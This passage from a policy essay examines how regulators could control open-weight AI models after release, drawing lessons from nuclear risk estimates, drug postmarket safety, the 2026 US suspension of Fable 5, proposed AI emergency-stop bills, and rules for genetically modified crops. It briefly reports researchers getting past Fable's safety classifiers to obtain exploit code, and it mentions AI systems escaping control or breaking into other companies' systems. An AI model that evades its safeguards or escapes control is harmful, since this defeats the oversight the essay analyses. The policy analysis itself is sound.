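Nuclear regulators have the same problem. If 100 reactors ran for ten years without a core melting, that would be 1,000 reactor-years of operation, and regulators could conclude from the 3/n rule only that the meltdown rate was probably below one per 333 reactor-years. That would be weak assurance against an accident that could contaminate a region.

Analysts learn more by breaking the accident into more common events. A reactor core might melt if a plant lost its outside power, its backup generators failed to start and its operators could not restore power in time. Plants lose outside power often enough for analysts to count the losses, and operators test the generators about once a month. Analysts can combine these records to estimate the rate of an accident that has never happened at that plant.

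The estimates still depend on whether the failures are independent. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 30 years and has two generators, each of which fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, the plant will lose all power about once in 300,000 years. But if a shared fault, such as contaminated fuel, disables both generators once in 1,000 attempts, the plant is about 11 times as likely to lose all power. The tsunami at Fukushima was a shared cause on a much larger scale.

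Operating experience can expose such mistakes. In 1975 a study for the NRC put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. Four years later, part of the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted, when American reactors had run for fewer than 1,000 reactor-years. If the estimate had been right, the chance of a core melting by then would have been below 5 percent. One accident could have been bad luck, but it was a strong reason to re-examine the assumptions. Because the plants held continuing licences, the NRC could act on what it found.

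AI testers have begun to break dangers into steps as well. The long biology questions in the gpt-oss study followed five stages of making a biological weapon, from the initial idea to releasing the weapon. But nobody has records of how often real attackers attempt each stage, how often they fail and how much a model changes their chances. Without that data, testers can identify the steps where a model helps but can't calculate the risk of an attack.

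### What drug approvals miss

Medicines are perhaps a closer comparison, because the regulator decides on a new product after limited tests and many more people then use it. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Nicholas Downing and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years and counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on an American drug label) and official safety communications.

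The study found 123 such events, which affected 71 of the drugs, or 32 percent. The first event for an affected drug came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Events were about twice as frequent among drugs that had received accelerated approval, and also among those that the agency approved close to its deadline. The study can't show that haste caused the problems, but the association might matter to a regulator that had eleven days to examine a model.

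Many of the drugs remained worth using, and some events concerned risks that doctors could manage, so these figures don't mean that a third of the approvals were mistakes. The study counts only problems that led to official action, so it misses any that nobody noticed.

Most of the pivotal trials behind US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drug approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and last six months or less. By the 3/n rule, if no patient in a trial of 1,000 has a particular reaction, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. A trial may also end before slower reactions appear. Efalizumab, a psoriasis drug that the FDA approved in 2003, left the American market in 2009 after several patients who had taken it for more than three years developed a rare and often fatal brain infection.

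Like a drug, a published model could have delayed effects, for instance if people needed years to build the tools that made it dangerous. But users may also search for ways to make the model harmful, or modify it after release to do new things, which rarely happens with drugs. Pre-release tests of open models therefore have to anticipate more than drug trials do.

### What later evidence is still good for

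Of the 123 events that Downing and colleagues counted, only three were withdrawals. The other 120 were warnings and safety communications, which told people more about the drug but left it on the market. So even a regulator that can withdraw a product mostly uses later evidence to inform people about it, and a regulator can still do some of this when the product is a file that nobody can recall.

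A regulator might learn, for example, that criminals were using a published model to find flaws in a common type of hospital software. It could warn the manufacturer and the hospitals, who could then repair the flaws. If the danger was biological, the regulator could tell companies that make DNA to order which sequences to check for. Tse and colleagues likewise say that when a published model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, the response has to shift from the model to the ecosystem around it.

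Doctors and patients use drug labels to avoid harm, but an attacker may use a public warning of this kind to cause it. The regulator may therefore need to tell the people who can fix the problem before it tells everyone else. Some harms have no quick remedy even if the warning comes early.

Evidence gathered after release is probably most useful for decisions about the next model. If people misuse a model that passed its tests, the regulator can find out what the tests missed and change them before a successor arrives. If a misuse it feared doesn't appear, and investigators would probably have noticed it, the regulator can relax its requirements. Moonshot published a successor to K3 within four months, so a regulator might use such lessons soon.

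Premise 3 is therefore right about the model the regulator has already approved. But the regulator still has a reason to keep collecting evidence, because each release also tests the regulator's methods for later ones.

### Who can watch a model in private use?

A developer can't see what people do with copies of a model on their own machines. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI acknowledges this, and Özcan and colleagues report that it encourages developers of open models to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation and informing downstream users about risks.

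Others can see some of what happens after an open model is released. Companies that sell access to the model run it on their own servers, so they can look for abuse among their customers. Platforms such as Hugging Face can see which altered versions people upload and how often others download them. Developers of hosted models can report the kinds of misuse they find on their own services, and Tse and colleagues suggest using those reports to infer what people may be doing with similar models in private. Police, hospitals and companies that investigate computer break-ins may find traces of a model's use after an attack.

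Each of these groups sees a biased sample. A careful attacker would avoid commercial hosts, and a victim may never discover that an attacker used AI. Developers can add hidden signals, known as watermarks, to a model's output. They can also put identifying marks in its weights so that investigators can trace altered versions. Both are harder to preserve in open models, because users can retrain the model or change how it produces text. A shared system for reporting incidents would help combine the evidence, but it would miss attacks that nobody recognised.

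Years without an attack would be some evidence of safety if investigators were likely to notice one. Özcan and colleagues therefore went a little too far when they warned in July 2025 that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse was not evidence of safety. But when most use is private, a lack of reports may only mean that nobody could see what was happening.

A regulator can also keep testing the model itself. Once the weights are public, a government laboratory can download them without asking the developer's permission and test the model for years with each new scaffold and retraining method. Independent researchers can do the same and check each other's results. These tests would not reveal who was misusing the model, but they could show that it had become more dangerous than it seemed at release, perhaps before an attacker found out.

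## Whom a regulator can still compel after release

A regulator that discovers a danger in a published model can warn people, but to do more it must find somebody it can order to act. Although no single party controls a published model, developers, download sites, cloud companies and users each still control something, and a regulator can give orders to many of them. Premise 4, that after release a regulator can compel nobody who controls the model, is plainly untrue for hosted models, as the American government demonstrated in June 2026.

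### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different protections. Fable 5 was for general use, and its filters, called classifiers, blocked requests and answers that looked like help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

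On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence for any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, to access two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

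The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. It says many less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is correct, the order withdrew capabilities that people could easily get elsewhere.

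Access returned in stages:

- 26 June: A second letter let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. It did not mention exemptions for Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the negotiations had made significant progress, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.
- 30 June: The government lifted the controls on both models.
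- 1 July: Fable 5 came back for users worldwide with a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but also flags more harmless coding requests.

Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions for longer, as the National Law Review reported in July.

This would have been an impressive response if the danger had been as serious as the government feared. With one letter, the government cut off all of a model's users within hours. It could then let selected defenders back in, wait for a repair and restore access for everyone else. It could do none of this with a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

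### A power with no published standard

The letter's legal basis was weaker than its effect. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, identify two grounds for it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that particular exports need a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that they will benefit a foreign military-intelligence service. It does this in an "is-informed" letter, which it doesn't have to publish.

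Commerce was using these powers in a new way. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised that remote use of software on somebody else's servers was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. The military-intelligence rule also concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country.

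Its application to foreigners inside the United States relied on the older idea of a "deemed export". American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, says in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted its controls on emerging technology from this rule because of the likely effect on American business.

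An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority. Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also objected. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what standard and evidence the department had used, whether open-weight models that remained in public use could do the same things, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

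At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks and that an is-informed letter needed no review by other departments (S&P Global, 2026). He named the government's AI testing institute as the body that makes such assessments. Anthropic says that researchers from the same institute tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The two statements are compatible, because strong safeguards can still have a gap, but nobody outside the government can check them against a published assessment.

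No public evidence shows that the government acted in bad faith, but there were grounds for suspicion. In February the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in March a court had blocked parts of that action. The report about Fable came from Amazon, which sells its own AI models. Officials who can shut down a product by private letter under unpublished criteria could do so to settle a political quarrel or help a competitor, and the target would have trouble proving it. The NRC's powers over reactors are at least as drastic, but the agency works from published rules, and a company can contest its orders at a hearing.

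Using the power also gives customers a reason to avoid models subject to it. At a summit in June, President Macron of France warned that other countries would suffer if the United States could switch off their AI overnight. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown, which they regard as a response. Z.AI must have trained the model and prepared most of the release beforehand, so the shutdown probably affected how it marketed the model more than when it released it. Graylin and Rosenwasser are more convincing in their wider concern that a government that often switches off hosted models may push users towards published ones, which it can't switch off.

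### Developers

The developer is usually the easiest party to find after publication. A regulator could order it to remove its official downloads, close its own hosted version and stop supporting the model. The regulator could also demand training records and test results, which would help others detect misuse or repair whatever the model attacks.

The developer may also still have some private legal rights. Moonshot could refuse to renew its agreements with large companies that sell access to Kimi K3. Z.AI has less to withhold, because it published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model.

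An earlier order against a software company shows the limits of regulating through the supplier. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States and, from late September, from sending updates to American customers. People who kept using the software faced no penalty, and none was needed, because antivirus software soon loses much of its value without updates. But a published model keeps working without them, and someone who wants to misuse it has little need for the developer's support.

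Many developers of open-weight models are in China, beyond the reach of most American orders. Their own government can compel them and has begun to show an interest in doing so. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed 40 additions to its list of controlled technologies, including some AI technologies, and required exporters to register transfers of them in the meantime. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies have to register if they sell or license a technology abroad or give a foreign entity control of it. It is less clear whether posting a model's weights for free counts as exporting it. Even if it does, the rules would mostly control later releases.

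### Download sites

Hugging Face is subject to American law, so a regulator could order it to remove a model and look for copies uploaded by others. The site can find exact copies by comparing hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so finding altered or compressed versions would require another method, such as checking whether a model behaves like the banned one.

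People who want the file could then go to a site in another country, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, or use BitTorrent, which lets users send pieces of a file to each other without a central site. Mistral released one of its models in December 2023 by posting a BitTorrent link. An order against download sites would therefore work best if few people were determined to get the model.

### Cloud companies

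Cloud companies control the computing power that even a determined user may need to run a very large model. They also know who pays for it. It matters here whether the company offers the model itself or only rents out machines.

A company that sells access to K3 knows it is running K3, and a regulator could order it to stop, to check its customers' identities or to block certain requests. People who use a published model through a host are therefore subject to much the same controls as users of a closed model, except that they can move to another host.

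A company that rents out computers usually doesn't know which model a customer has loaded. It could scan storage for known files, but the customer can encrypt or alter them. More intrusive scanning would expose the private data of every hospital, bank and law firm that rents the same computers. The company could instead watch for patterns of use that suggest a large model is running, but it would learn little about which model it was or what it was doing.

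Orders to cloud companies matter most for the largest models, and work best against people who cannot easily buy the hardware or rent it in a country that ignores the order.

### Businesses and private users

A regulator can easily compel companies that build products on a published model, because they have offices, customers, auditors and often insurers. Most would obey a ban even without inspections. But few of them are likely to be the people a regulator fears, and a ban would make them rebuild products that were doing no harm. A regulator might do better to require specific precautions, such as keeping filters on, reporting misuse or replacing a faulty version by a certain date.

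Some of these companies also change the model, which can make them responsible for it. Under the European Commission's guidelines for the AI Act, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally counts as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Very few companies use that much, and removing a model's safeguards takes far less.

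Private users are the hardest to reach. A state could make it a crime to possess a particular model, much as it bans certain weapons, but police can't see what someone runs on a machine at home. They would mostly find the model after arresting the person for something else. A possession offence could still be useful, because police who found the model while investigating a suspected plot could make an arrest before any attack. Using a model to attack people is already illegal, so banning that use would add little.

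### Do bans bind only the law-abiding?

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the government should ban models that fail a mandatory safety assessment, whether or not their weights are public. He thinks it could enforce a ban by ordering intermediaries to act, because people who want a banned model would have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on the servers of a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and both are subject to American law.

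MacCarthy quotes the opposite view from Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI. Peng says weights spread worldwide within minutes, so a US ban would stop legitimate American companies and researchers while bad actors abroad downloaded the model anyway. MacCarthy answers that people say the same about guns. Governments ban guns and many other things even though some criminals ignore the bans, and he thinks this makes the public safer. A banned model would move to the dark web, where most companies and ordinary users would not want to go.

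Not all of MacCarthy's examples support his argument. Somebody has to make or smuggle each illegal gun, whereas one copy of a model can supply everyone. Copyright infringement, another of his examples, is a closer match, and pirated films are still easy to find after decades of enforcement. He is right that a ban can work without stopping everyone, but how well it works depends on who causes the harm.

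Suppose that 1,000 people would misuse a model, each with a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 63 percent. A ban that deters 95 percent of them leaves 50 people and lowers the chance to about 5 percent, so a ban can prevent most of the danger even if some people ignore it. But if nearly all the danger comes from five skilled groups and the ban deters none of them, the risk barely changes, even if the ban stops almost everyone else.

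Many people commit fraud and harassment, and most choose whatever tool is convenient, so a ban could deter many of them. A ban seems less likely to deter people who would make biological weapons, at least while making one still takes rare skills. If models reduce the skill required, more of the danger will come from people a ban could deter.

MacCarthy accepts that enforcement is harder against servers, companies and customers in other countries. He wants the United States to cooperate with China and to let foreign models into its market only if they meet American safety rules. This would give Chinese developers a commercial reason to comply before release. It wouldn't help much with a model already in circulation unless both governments also agreed to act against download sites and cloud providers in their own countries.

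### Published weights under export law

The power that Commerce used in June applies to items covered by the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations generally exclude unclassified technology and software that is already public and that people may freely pass on. So the department could require a licence to let a Canadian use Fable 5 through a website, but it probably couldn't use the same power to require one before a Canadian downloaded an open model's weights.

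A January 2025 rule required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, with a presumption of refusal for most. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text remains in the regulations. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out, the rule excludes weights that developers have released to the public. The law as written is therefore stricter about models that an authority could later withdraw than about models it could not.

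Once anyone in the world can download a file, requiring a licence to send it abroad protects nothing, so an effective control would have to apply before publication. It is uncertain whether Commerce could stop a first publication with a letter like the one in June. The weights are unpublished until the developer uploads them, so the control might still apply, but a court might see the order as a restraint on speech.

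Commerce wrote the exclusion for published material into its regulations and can narrow it. In 2020 it did so for files that can direct a machine to make the frame or receiver of a gun. Those files remain under export control even when someone posts them online. A similar exception for dangerous weights would give the department authority over American companies that host or redistribute them.

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. Specialised chips are one candidate. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department attached nine conditions to sales of certain Nvidia chips to China, including a promise by cloud companies not to transfer model weights trained on those chips. A condition on chips can restrict what large companies do with a model, because they will need more chips later, but it has much less effect on anyone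 who already owns the few chips they need.

An article in Just Security opposes general export controls on open models. It argues that the controls would require developers to check who was downloading, which would destroy the openness that makes the models valuable, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. The second objection is strong because export rules are aimed at foreign recipients.

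### Recall under the EU's AI Act

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act seems to answer premise 4. It lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

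The Commission can also tell a provider to comply with its other duties under the Act. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can tell the provider to reduce that risk. Before the Commission uses these powers, its AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make the provider's promises in that dialogue binding. This gives a provider much more warning and explanation than Anthropic received in June, though it is unclear how fast the process could move in an urgent case.

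The Act defines recall for AI systems, which are finished products, but has no separate definition for the models inside them. Recalling a system means trying to get it returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled, while withdrawing it means preventing further supply. For a hosted model, the two are nearly the same, because the provider can disable the service for everybody.

Withdrawing published weights would fairly clearly mean removing the files and no longer offering the model in Europe. Recall is harder to interpret, because the provider can't retrieve or disable other people's copies. Since the definition covers measures that *aim* at these results, the Commission could perhaps accept serious efforts as compliance even if many copies stayed in use. Such efforts might include contacting known users, asking download sites to remove copies and offering a safer replacement.

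National authorities in the EU have separate powers over AI systems, so they could order a business to withdraw a product built on the model. Together, the two sets of powers could remove a dangerous model from much of the European economy. They would not reach private users, and a provider with no business or assets in Europe might ignore a fine.

### Emergency powers in American proposals

Two of the four members of Congress who questioned the June directive introduced bills the following month. Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act and Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which he wrote with Nathaniel Moran, would both give the government an explicit power to stop a dangerous model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress.

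| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce, by order | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security, by order | After an incident such as loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
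| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | A near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding of danger. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. These rules address most of the complaints about the June letter.

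They also fit published weights reasonably well up to the moment of release. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), deploying a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify, so the Secretary could order a developer not to publish. The bill also lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that had hosted a model for months could not rely on its old assessment alone when it decided to publish.

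After release, the power is much narrower. The orders apply to a "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A download site or cloud company that only handles somebody else's model doesn't meet this definition. A company that fine-tunes a published model with a little computing probably doesn't either, though this is arguable because the bill counts the original training towards the model's total. The Secretary could order the developer to take down its own copy, but couldn't give orders to most of the people who had other copies.

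Another provision might make this gap worse. According to the summary, the emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from another improvised use of export law. Read literally, the provision might also stop officials from using other powers against hosts of a published model on the same grounds, even though the emergency orders don't reach those hosts. Congress could fix this by extending the orders to companies that knowingly distribute or host a dangerous model.

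The bill is also ambiguous about marginal risk. It counts help with a weapon as catastrophic only if that help is "not publicly available", which suggests that a capability already found in open models would not qualify. But a separate exclusion for publicly accessible information applies only if the source is not a foundation model, the bill's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. Officials could use that wording to restrict a model even if an open one gives the same answers. The four members raised nearly the same question about Fable 5, so it is worth settling before the next emergency.

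The *AI Kill Switch Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would require certain developers to stay able to shut their systems down. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, they would also have to be able to slow or suspend them, so that the government could begin with a milder order. Tom's Hardware reports in *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* that defying an emergency shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day.

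No developer can keep this ability over copies on other people's machines. If the duty covered those copies, it would in effect forbid covered developers from publishing weights, but if it covered only systems the developer runs, it would not apply to published copies. The narrower reading better fits Lieu's argument for urgency, which concerns "closed-weight models" that had broken into other companies' systems (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

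Many publishers of open weights might fall outside the bill. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training computing cost more than $100 million. A company that gives its weights away may earn much less from them, however many people use the model. The bill's triggers also fit published weights poorly. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* describes incidents in which a system escapes control or does unintended harm, but the main worry about published weights is deliberate misuse. If the government has to wait for deaths or damage before it acts, the weights may already have been public for months.

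Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would need a court order to stop a model, and other federal agencies could not suspend one at all. The proposal is understandable, given that Anthropic lost its two newest products to a letter, and it would make the power harder to abuse. American judges can issue temporary orders within a day, so the process needn't be slow. But a court order normally binds only the parties to the case and people who knowingly act with them. It would stop a developer from publishing a model, and perhaps a partner from distributing it on the developer's behalf, but it would not stop someone unconnected to them who had downloaded the weights a month earlier.

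None of these proposals is law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the Democratic majorities elected in November to press for rules on the most advanced models, but divided government makes the result uncertain. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee when LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page last recorded an action, and bills that don't pass before the new Congress begins in January must be reintroduced.

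### California's attempt at a shutdown duty

California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to have, before training began, the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". Developers of open-weight models objected that early versions of the bill seemed to make them responsible for copies they could not control. Wiener narrowed the duty, so the final version covered only training, models and altered versions under the developer's control.

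This made the duty possible to obey, but it also let a developer comply after publication by switching off its own servers while every other copy kept running. Other parts of the bill required developers, before releasing a model, to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly to its focus on the largest and most expensive models, saying that smaller ones might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November 2026 and has proposed federal safety requirements for AI.

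SB 1047 also included a lesser-known shutdown duty for companies that run large computing clusters. They would have had to identify any customer who bought enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, and be able to shut down the machines that customer was using to train or run models. The duty would have fallen on a company able to carry out the shutdown, even if the customer was running weights published by someone else.

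But the threshold was too high to catch most people who only want to run a model. Covered models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and the 32 older chips on which Hyperstack ran K3 would need about a century at full speed to do that many. To reach such customers, a law would need a much lower threshold, and cloud companies would then have to check the identities of a great many innocent people.

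## How regulators permit the release of organisms that reproduce

Governments had to decide whether to release things they couldn't recall long before anyone published model weights. Crops shed seed and pollen, and insects imported to eat weeds breed and fly away. Some approvals for these organisms are one-time permissions, but others are not, so permanence alone doesn't force regulators to put everything into one decision. In the United States, one agency can give up control of a genetically modified maize for good while another keeps the same maize under conditions for as long as anyone sells it. The European Union puts a time limit on its consents.

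### The US Department of Agriculture

A company that wants to test a genetically modified plant outdoors usually needs permission from the US Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). To sell the plant freely, the company petitions for a "determination of nonregulated status". It submits field-trial results and other data, including anything it knows that counts against its case.

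APHIS then asks whether the plant is likely to be a plant pest. The legal definition covers insects, fungi, viruses, parasitic plants and other organisms that injure plants, but not plants that are merely troublesome weeds. If APHIS finds a plant pest risk unlikely, it has to approve the petition. It then has no authority to require permits for planting or moving the plant, or its offspring from crosses with ordinary plants, according to APHIS's *The Scotts Company and Monsanto Company Petition* (2016).

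This is close to a one-time permission, and APHIS has granted it readily. High Country News reported that by 2018 the agency had received 127 petitions and denied none, though companies had withdrawn a few. APHIS still uses the procedure, and in October 2026 it stopped regulating a marigold with red petals (*APHIS Deregulates African Marigold Engineered to Produce Red Flowers*, National Law Review, 2026).

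A court can still undo a determination. In 2007 a federal judge overturned the approval of a weedkiller-resistant alfalfa because APHIS had not properly studied its environmental effects. He stopped new planting but let farmers keep the alfalfa they had already planted, which covered more than 200,000 acres, if they met conditions such as cleaning shared equipment. APHIS approved the alfalfa again in 2011.

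### The European Union

Under the European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), a company applies to one member state for consent to sell a genetically modified organism throughout the EU. It must supply an environmental risk assessment and data from earlier research and trials. The directive's preamble calls for developers to reduce containment and increase the scale of release gradually, taking each new step only if the previous one gives them grounds to continue.

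The company also has to propose how long the consent should last, up to ten years, and submit a plan for monitoring the organism after sales begin. The monitoring is meant to test the assumptions behind the risk assessment, for example that a crop will rarely cross with a wild relative, and to detect harm that nobody anticipated. The monitoring period can differ from the consent period, as the European Commission's *Guidance notes supplementing Annex VII to Directive 2001/18/EC* (2002) points out, so the company may have to continue monitoring after its right to sell has expired.

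If new evidence of a risk appears, the company must act immediately to protect people and the environment and tell the authority. A member state with new evidence can provisionally restrict or ban the organism on its territory. Member states can also opt out of growing a modified crop, according to EU Monitor.

The time limit has been weaker in practice than on paper. Monsanto's insect-resistant maize MON810 received a ten-year authorisation in 1998, under an earlier law. Inf'OGM, a French organisation that monitors modified crops, reports that Monsanto applied for renewal in good time, in May 2007. European scientists took about two years to assess the risks, and member states did not vote until about ten years after the application. Farmers could keep planting the maize throughout, because EU law extends an authorisation while a renewal is pending. An expiry date forces regulators to make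 a new decision only if the permission ends without one.

### The Environmental Protection Agency

Some modified crops produce their own insecticide, usually a protein from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). In the United States, these crops need both a pesticide registration from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and APHIS's approval. APHIS stopped regulating one of them, a maize called MON 95275 that resists corn rootworm, in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *USDA Deregulates Corn Engineered For Insect Resistance* (2026), but EPA kept its authority over the insecticide in the plant.

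Before registering such a crop, EPA wants studies of its effects on human health and on insects and other animals that the insecticide isn't meant to kill. It also examines how far the new genes might spread and how quickly pests might become resistant. It can register a crop and demand more evidence afterwards. EPA's *Biopesticides Registration Action Document* (2001) set deadlines for further data on the effects of continued use of Bt maize.

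The most unusual condition is the refuge, an area of ordinary maize or cotton that farmers plant near the Bt crop. Suppose ten resistant moths survive in a Bt field. If they can mate only with each other, their offspring will be resistant too. But if a nearby refuge produces 990 ordinary moths and all the moths mate at random, each resistant moth has only about a 1 percent chance of mating with another resistant moth. Most of the resistant moths' offspring will then inherit just one copy of the resistance gene, and a plant that makes enough of the insecticide can usually kill them.

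EPA's *Insect Resistance Management for Bt Plant-Incorporated Protectants* lists the required refuge sizes. Maize with one Bt protein against moths requires a refuge of 20 percent in the Corn Belt and 50 percent in cotton regions, where the same pest feeds on both crops. Maize with two or more proteins against the same pest requires 5 percent and 20 percent, respectively. Some companies mix ordinary seed into the bag, so farmers plant a refuge automatically.

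EPA puts most of the work of enforcement on the company that holds the registration:

- It must have growers sign an agreement to follow the refuge rules.
- It surveys growers anonymously and visits farms to check.
- It tests pests for resistance every year and reports the results to EPA.
- If it finds a resistant population, it has to contain it, for example by restricting use of the crop in that area.

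A grower who breaks the refuge rules gets a warning and a return visit. After a second year of violations, the grower can lose access to the company's Bt seed for the following season. Losing access is a serious penalty because most maize farmers buy new hybrid seed every year.

The system works imperfectly. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, an American consumer group, reported in 2009 that about a quarter of growers who had to plant refuges were breaking the rules. The same year, scientists found rootworms in Iowa that survived on one type of Bt maize. EPA says refuges have largely succeeded in delaying resistance. It has since changed the rules for rootworm, including a phase-out of crops that rely on a single protein, which it could do because the registrations were still in force.

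EPA can also cancel a registration or let it expire. When the registrations of Monsanto's MON 863 maize expired in 2010, EPA (2010) issued a cancellation order with terms for selling and using existing stocks.

In 1998 EPA registered StarLink maize for animal feed and industrial use only, because it couldn't rule out that the maize's new protein caused allergies. Two years later the maize turned up in taco shells, and food companies recalled hundreds of products. The registration ended in 2001. Grain handlers kept finding traces for years, but by 2008 so little remained that federal agencies no longer thought routine testing was necessary.

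StarLink could nearly disappear because maize holds its seeds on the cob and rarely survives for long unless someone plants it, so stopping sales came close to a recall. But the original condition failed because it relied on thousands of farmers and grain handlers to keep two identical-looking kinds of maize apart. EPA said afterwards that it would no longer approve such crops for feed alone.

### The bentgrass that escaped

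Creeping bentgrass survives much better than maize without human help. In the 1990s Scotts, a lawn-care company, and Monsanto began developing a version that could tolerate the weedkiller glyphosate, sold as Roundup. Greenkeepers would then be able to spray a golf green and kill the weeds without killing the bentgrass.

APHIS had not approved the grass for sale but had allowed large field trials. Starting in 2002, growers planted 421 acres in Jefferson County, Oregon, inside a control area far from the valley where most of the state's grass-seed farmers work. In August 2003, two windstorms blew seed out of the rows of cut grass. Pollen also carried the resistance gene to plants up to 13 miles beyond the control area.

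Carol Mallory-Smith, a weed scientist at Oregon State University, told High Country News she had warned APHIS beforehand that permitting the seed fields amounted to deregulation. The trial permit turned out to be the decision to release, although legally it only allowed a test. Meta's restricted release of its first Llama model to researchers went wrong in much the same way.

In 2007 Scotts agreed to pay $500,000, the largest penalty the law allowed. It was also responsible for finding the escaped grass and killing it where possible (Capital Press, 2016). In 2010 landowners found the grass in Malheur County, Oregon, where nobody had planted it. It had probably crossed the Snake River from trial fields in Idaho. The grass trapped sediment in irrigation ditches and slowed the water. In summer, Roundup was the only weedkiller farmers could legally use near water.

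Years of surveys and spraying kept the grass scarce but did not eradicate it. In spring 2015 Scotts surveyed about 179,000 acres in three counties and found 624 plants. Scotts removed the whole population from one island in the Snake River, and later surveys found no plants there.

That September the department signed a ten-year agreement with Scotts. The company promised not to sell the grass for the life of the patent and to continue its control work for about three more years. After that, it would mostly have to provide only advice and a website. Scotts and Monsanto then petitioned APHIS to stop regulating the grass, and APHIS agreed in January 2017.

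APHIS granted the petition because it had no legal basis for regulating the grass once its *Record of Decision* concluded that the grass was unlikely to be a plant pest. The agency also expected little harm, since landowners could dig the grass up or use other weedkillers. It said it had no jurisdiction over the escaped plants, so refusing the petition would not have changed their status.

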